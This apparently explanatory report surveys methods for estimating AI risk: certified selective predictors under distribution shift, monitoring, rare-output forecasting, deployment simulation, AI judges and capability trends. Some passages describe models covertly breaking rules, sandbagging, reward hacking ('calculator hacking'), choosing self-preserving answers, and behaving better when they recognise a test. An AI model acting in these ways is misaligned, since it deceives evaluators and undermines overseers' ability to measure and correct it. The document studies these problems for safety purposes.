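*Available Guardrails*, a September 2026 preprint by Priye, Wang and colleagues, measured how well monitoring and retraining work when a model already has a statistical guarantee. It studied selective predictors, which answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise abstain. A predictor receives a certificate if a test on fresh labelled cases shows, with high confidence, that its answers meet a target such as 90% correct. The certificate applies only to the distribution those cases came from.

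The researchers tested distribution shift with CLINC150, a collection of user requests that a model must sort by purpose. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the listed purposes. The researchers trained five models and ran 30 repetitions with each, keeping the requests used for calibration separate from those used for deployment. They fixed eleven scenarios in advance. Some scenarios changed the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. Others counted a fraction of the confident, correct answers as errors, which created a conditional shift without changing the inputs.

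Reweighting worked for the label shift, but the predictor answered fewer requests. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the old predictor's answers were correct. Reweighting with the true frequencies raised this to 93.5%, and the predictor answered 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of its answers were correct.

To detect the conditional shift, which reweighting can't correct, the researchers tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. It detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes, which presumably means it raised the alarm in 11.3% of runs. A different monitor might have done better, because this one used a Bonferroni correction, which makes each check strict by dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm among all of them.

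Even if the shift had been noticed, the predictor would not have been able to answer as many requests as before. When the conditional shift affected 5% of cases, recalibration with fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but the predictor answered only 51.7% of requests, roughly half as many as before. At 10%, recalibration produced no certificate in any repetition, and the predictor stopped answering. Certification requires many more answered cases as the true error rate approaches the limit. In another calculation, Priye and colleagues certified 50 groups separately with an error limit of 10%. For an 80% chance of certifying a group, they needed 450 answered cases if its true error rate was 5%, and 13,407 if it was 9%.

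The conditional shift was artificial and especially hard to handle because it turned the model's most confident answers into errors. A real change might also alter the inputs or affect less confident answers first. The experiment shows that a monitor can miss a harmful shift for a long time, but the 11.3% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

### When the first harm is the catastrophe

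Monitoring limits how long a break can go unnoticed, so it protects well when the harms before detection are bearable. The device's operator learns of the doubling after about 13 harms, roughly seven more than would have occurred at the old rate. A bank can survive a few hundred loans priced at last year's risk. Monitoring works best when the change is large, the event is frequent and outcomes are known quickly.

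Suppose instead that the chance of a fatal accident on each use of a machine rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. Each use without an accident is slight evidence against a change, so the CUSUM score stays at zero until the first accident, which raises it by ln 1,000, or 6.9. The operator can reasonably set the alarm to sound at that score, since the old rate would produce only one false alarm per million uses on average. The test then detects the thousandfold increase after a single accident, about 1,000 uses after the break. A monitor that relies on accidents can hardly do better, but its alarm still comes too late for anyone killed in the first one. If that accident destroyed the whole enterprise, the alarm would also come too late for retraining to help.

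An earlier warning has to come from something that changes before the accident. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it suddenly falls out. Monitoring the machine's performance would reveal nothing wrong until then, but monitoring its inputs might detect the gradual change. In their experiments, which involved gradual shifts, the alarm always came before a failure. But they don't intend the method to trigger an emergency stop when something rare and sudden happens, because a single case arguably can't show whether the distribution has shifted.

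This kind of warning works only if the operator measures something that the loosening bolt affects and the bolt holds long enough for evidence to build up. A betting monitor like theirs needs at least 13 rounds. If the bolt snaps on the first use after a structural break, only a safeguard installed beforehand, such as a second bolt, can help.

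## Risk estimates about AI systems

AI developers try to estimate the probability of rare failures before they release a model, because they can't wait for the first serious accident. They may test the model on thousands of inputs, but users then send it billions. Developers and governments also forecast the abilities of later models, often by extending trends in test results.

### From a thousand test queries to a million

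A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, a developer can calculate its probability directly from the model, even if the model has never produced it.

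1. Calculate the elicitation probability, p, of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in a million.

This method applies extreme value theory to the scores and assumes that the shape parameter is zero. This is the same parameter that the bank with ten years of losses couldn't estimate.

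Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under a straight-line extrapolation it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%. Many queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also make one likely overall. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

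Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. These misses were on very small probabilities, and in absolute terms the average errors were below 0.02. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

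They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set had made such an answer the more likely one, forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

The longest extrapolation in these experiments covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

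Even when test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, the test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works especially well. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, but a million real queries will contain about 100. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested forecasts on real user prompts that a public data set had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

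No forecaster can fix this if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly divide the training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But a developer can do this only with inputs it has already collected, which won't include new tricks.

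### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top choice. They studied tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of three very small models. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

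Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a trigger occurs in one input in 10 million, an analyst might sample from a distribution where it occurs in one in 10. Each trigger then counts as a millionth of a case, because it is a million times more common in the sample. If 100 of 1,000 samples contain the trigger and only those 100 produce the output, the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or one in 10 million.

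Importance sampling works only if the analyst can find inputs that produce the output. The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton split the activity from each run into two parts, then combined each first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce an output that never occurred in the runs. In their experiments, this method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

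Later work in the same setting shows that the choice of method depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest outputs, while the method of recombining activity tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into more common stages. For example, eight successive stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method of recombining activity could do better because it tended to overestimate.

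All these estimates apply to a distribution of inputs that the researchers specified. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, every token was independent of the others, unlike in ordinary text. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that could occur in use. If no input is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, the risk in use is at most W times the risk in the test. If W were a million, a test risk of one in a billion would guarantee a risk in use of at most one in 1,000.

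For text, though, W can be enormous. If an attacker always sends the same 20-token prompt, and each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance in the test distribution, W is 10⁶⁰. No estimate from these experiments is nearly small enough.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the risk of a harmful answer one query at a time, which requires no assumption about the mix of queries. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the results to estimate the risk for the original. A developer who wants the total risk across queries still has to know what people will ask.

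### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

The most direct way to make test inputs resemble real inputs is to reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They use the share of replacements that show each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. After the release, they measure the same rates in conversations with the new model.

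The forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories were fixed before the outcomes were examined, although the method included a change made after the model's release. Across several releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time for categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where it could be compared with tests built from difficult past prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

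A stricter test compares the simulation with a forecast that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score over all 20 categories was no better than that forecast's. The simulation did better than the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

Williams and colleagues forecast that "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and this 21-fold error was their largest. With a perfect copy of the environment in which the model normally works, including its tools, the largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold, so the change in conversations from one model to the next was not the main cause of their largest errors.

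This suggests that the mix of ordinary conversations changed little between releases. It provides less evidence about new uses, because the simulation contains only what people asked the older model. The study also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. In September 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an assessment. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid such actions and tested it in 26 sets of artificial scenarios that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that a scenario might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that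 this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. If a later version recognises every test, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. This looks like a conditional shift to an evaluator who doesn't know which cue the model uses to recognise tests. Reweighting can't correct it if the cue appears in every test and in no real task.

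More realistic tests are one remedy. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their simulated conversations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests. Tests of longer tasks usually need an invented setting. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) recreated 50 real tasks and compared the artificial records with the real ones. Revising the scenarios in response to critiques made the settings more realistic. A realistic setting can still leave out the opportunity that would lead to misbehaviour, particularly if that opportunity has not yet arisen in use.

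### Judges moved to a new subject

People can't read a million conversations, so researchers often have another AI model judge them. Williams and colleagues did this before and after each release, which makes the two rates easier to compare, but the judge's errors can distort both. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, far more than the 1.7 per 100,000 they had forecast for calculator hacking.

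A judge can also become miscalibrated when the subject it is judging changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 AI judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, summarising and programming. They fitted a correction to each judge's probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, examining 1,176 such transfers in total.

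In the main group of 448 transfers, temperature scaling, which only makes a judge more or less confident, was compared with Platt scaling, which can also shift the judge's probabilities up or down.

| Correction | Made squared error worse, fitted in the old domain | Made squared error worse, fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

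Platt scaling worked much better with the labels, but the simpler correction was fairly safe even without them. The margins of error are wide because the transfers come from only eight judges and eight domains, and each test used 24 answers.

Reweighting the old data made no difference because a classifier could typically tell one domain's questions from another's perfectly, which left no overlap for reweighting to use. A team without labels from the new domain can't guarantee a repair without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove that the team's corrected probabilities could be wrong by 25 percentage points or more on average.

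The difference in the share of correct answers between two domains gave little warning of a harmful correction. It was only weakly related to the harm done, and the relation nearly disappeared when another model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab derived a valid test that rejects a bad correction, but with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of the harmful cases. A team with only a few labels would do better to use them for a new correction than for this test.

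### Capability trends that may have broken

A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet can't use that model's behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon", which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a similar measure for cybersecurity tasks, usually with an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, also includes AISI's own calculation from METR's data.

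| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, whole series since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AISI, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's data at 80% success, since late 2024, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

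Forecasts of AI time horizons depend heavily on the period used to estimate the growth rate. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Two years of growth at the rate for the whole series would raise it to about 70 hours, while growth at the rate since 2024 would raise it to about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work. An analyst who believes that a structural break occurred around 2024 should use the faster rate. But an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing the data can easily find a steeper stretch by chance.

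Part of the change came from the tests. In January 2026, METR introduced a new set of tasks, which lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR also had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20%. That is only about a third of one doubling, so it can't explain the gap between the doubling times of 196 and 89 days. But METR also found that its results depend more on analysts' choices as models come closer to solving every task.

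Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than predicted by AISI's earlier trends, which had doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months. AISI considers it unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. After an isolated jump, later models should stay the same distance above the old trend line, while a faster trend should widen the distance, though perhaps slowly. If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to 3, the predictions of the two explanations would take about eight months to differ by a factor of two. For comparison, the upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate.

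Waiting longer won't settle the question if the tests have become too easy. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt. AISI was already limiting how much text each model could process, because without the limit success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Detecting a structural break requires reliable data from before and after it, but these measurements became unreliable just as a break may have occurred.

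METR may take some time to measure a new model, or may not measure it at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, revisits a forecast that models would reach a 30-minute time horizon by the end of the decade on tasks they solve without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the forecasters' 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 benchmarks for GPT-5.5. The forecasters therefore need longer tasks to test the forecast properly.

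Forecasts by people have a mixed record too. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported it in July 2025. In a later review, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. These errors are correlated because the same general advances raised all the scores, much as one housing bust caused losses in many tranches of mortgage securities. The institute also found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophe.

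### Which estimates can be checked in time

Developers can most easily check risk estimates for misbehaviour that is frequent and does little harm each time. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a million replies contain about 350 cases, enough to reveal a 21-fold error soon after release. A developer that repeats this check over many releases also builds a record of how well calibrated its estimates are, at least for that kind of misbehaviour.

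A developer can check extrapolations from elicitation probabilities earlier, because it can calculate the chance of a harmful answer without giving that answer to anyone. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability during use as well. In the earlier example, the forecast was 2% for the worst of 100,000 queries and 5% for the worst of a million. If the highest probability after 100,000 queries is 20%, the developer can stop before reaching a million. This warning comes in time only if the risk rises gradually, because a new trick could take the highest probability from 2% to nearly 100% in a single query.

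Tests of a new model can check a capability forecast before anyone uses the model for an attack, as long as the tests remain hard enough. The results may still leave the risk itself uncertain. AISI's simulated company networks had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how well the models would do against defended systems. Still, a government that had planned on an 8-month doubling time would learn from the revision to 4.7 months that it had about 9 months instead of 16 to prepare for a fourfold increase.

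Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because they used tiny models, which they could run billions of times. Running a large model that often would take far too much computation. More runs would not help with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Even if such a model would cause a disaster in one real conversation in a million, its test record would be the same as a harmless model's. The Bayesian harm bound would cover this danger only if its set of theories included a model that behaves differently in real use. Without such a theory or some other evidence, no observation could correct the estimate before the disaster happened.
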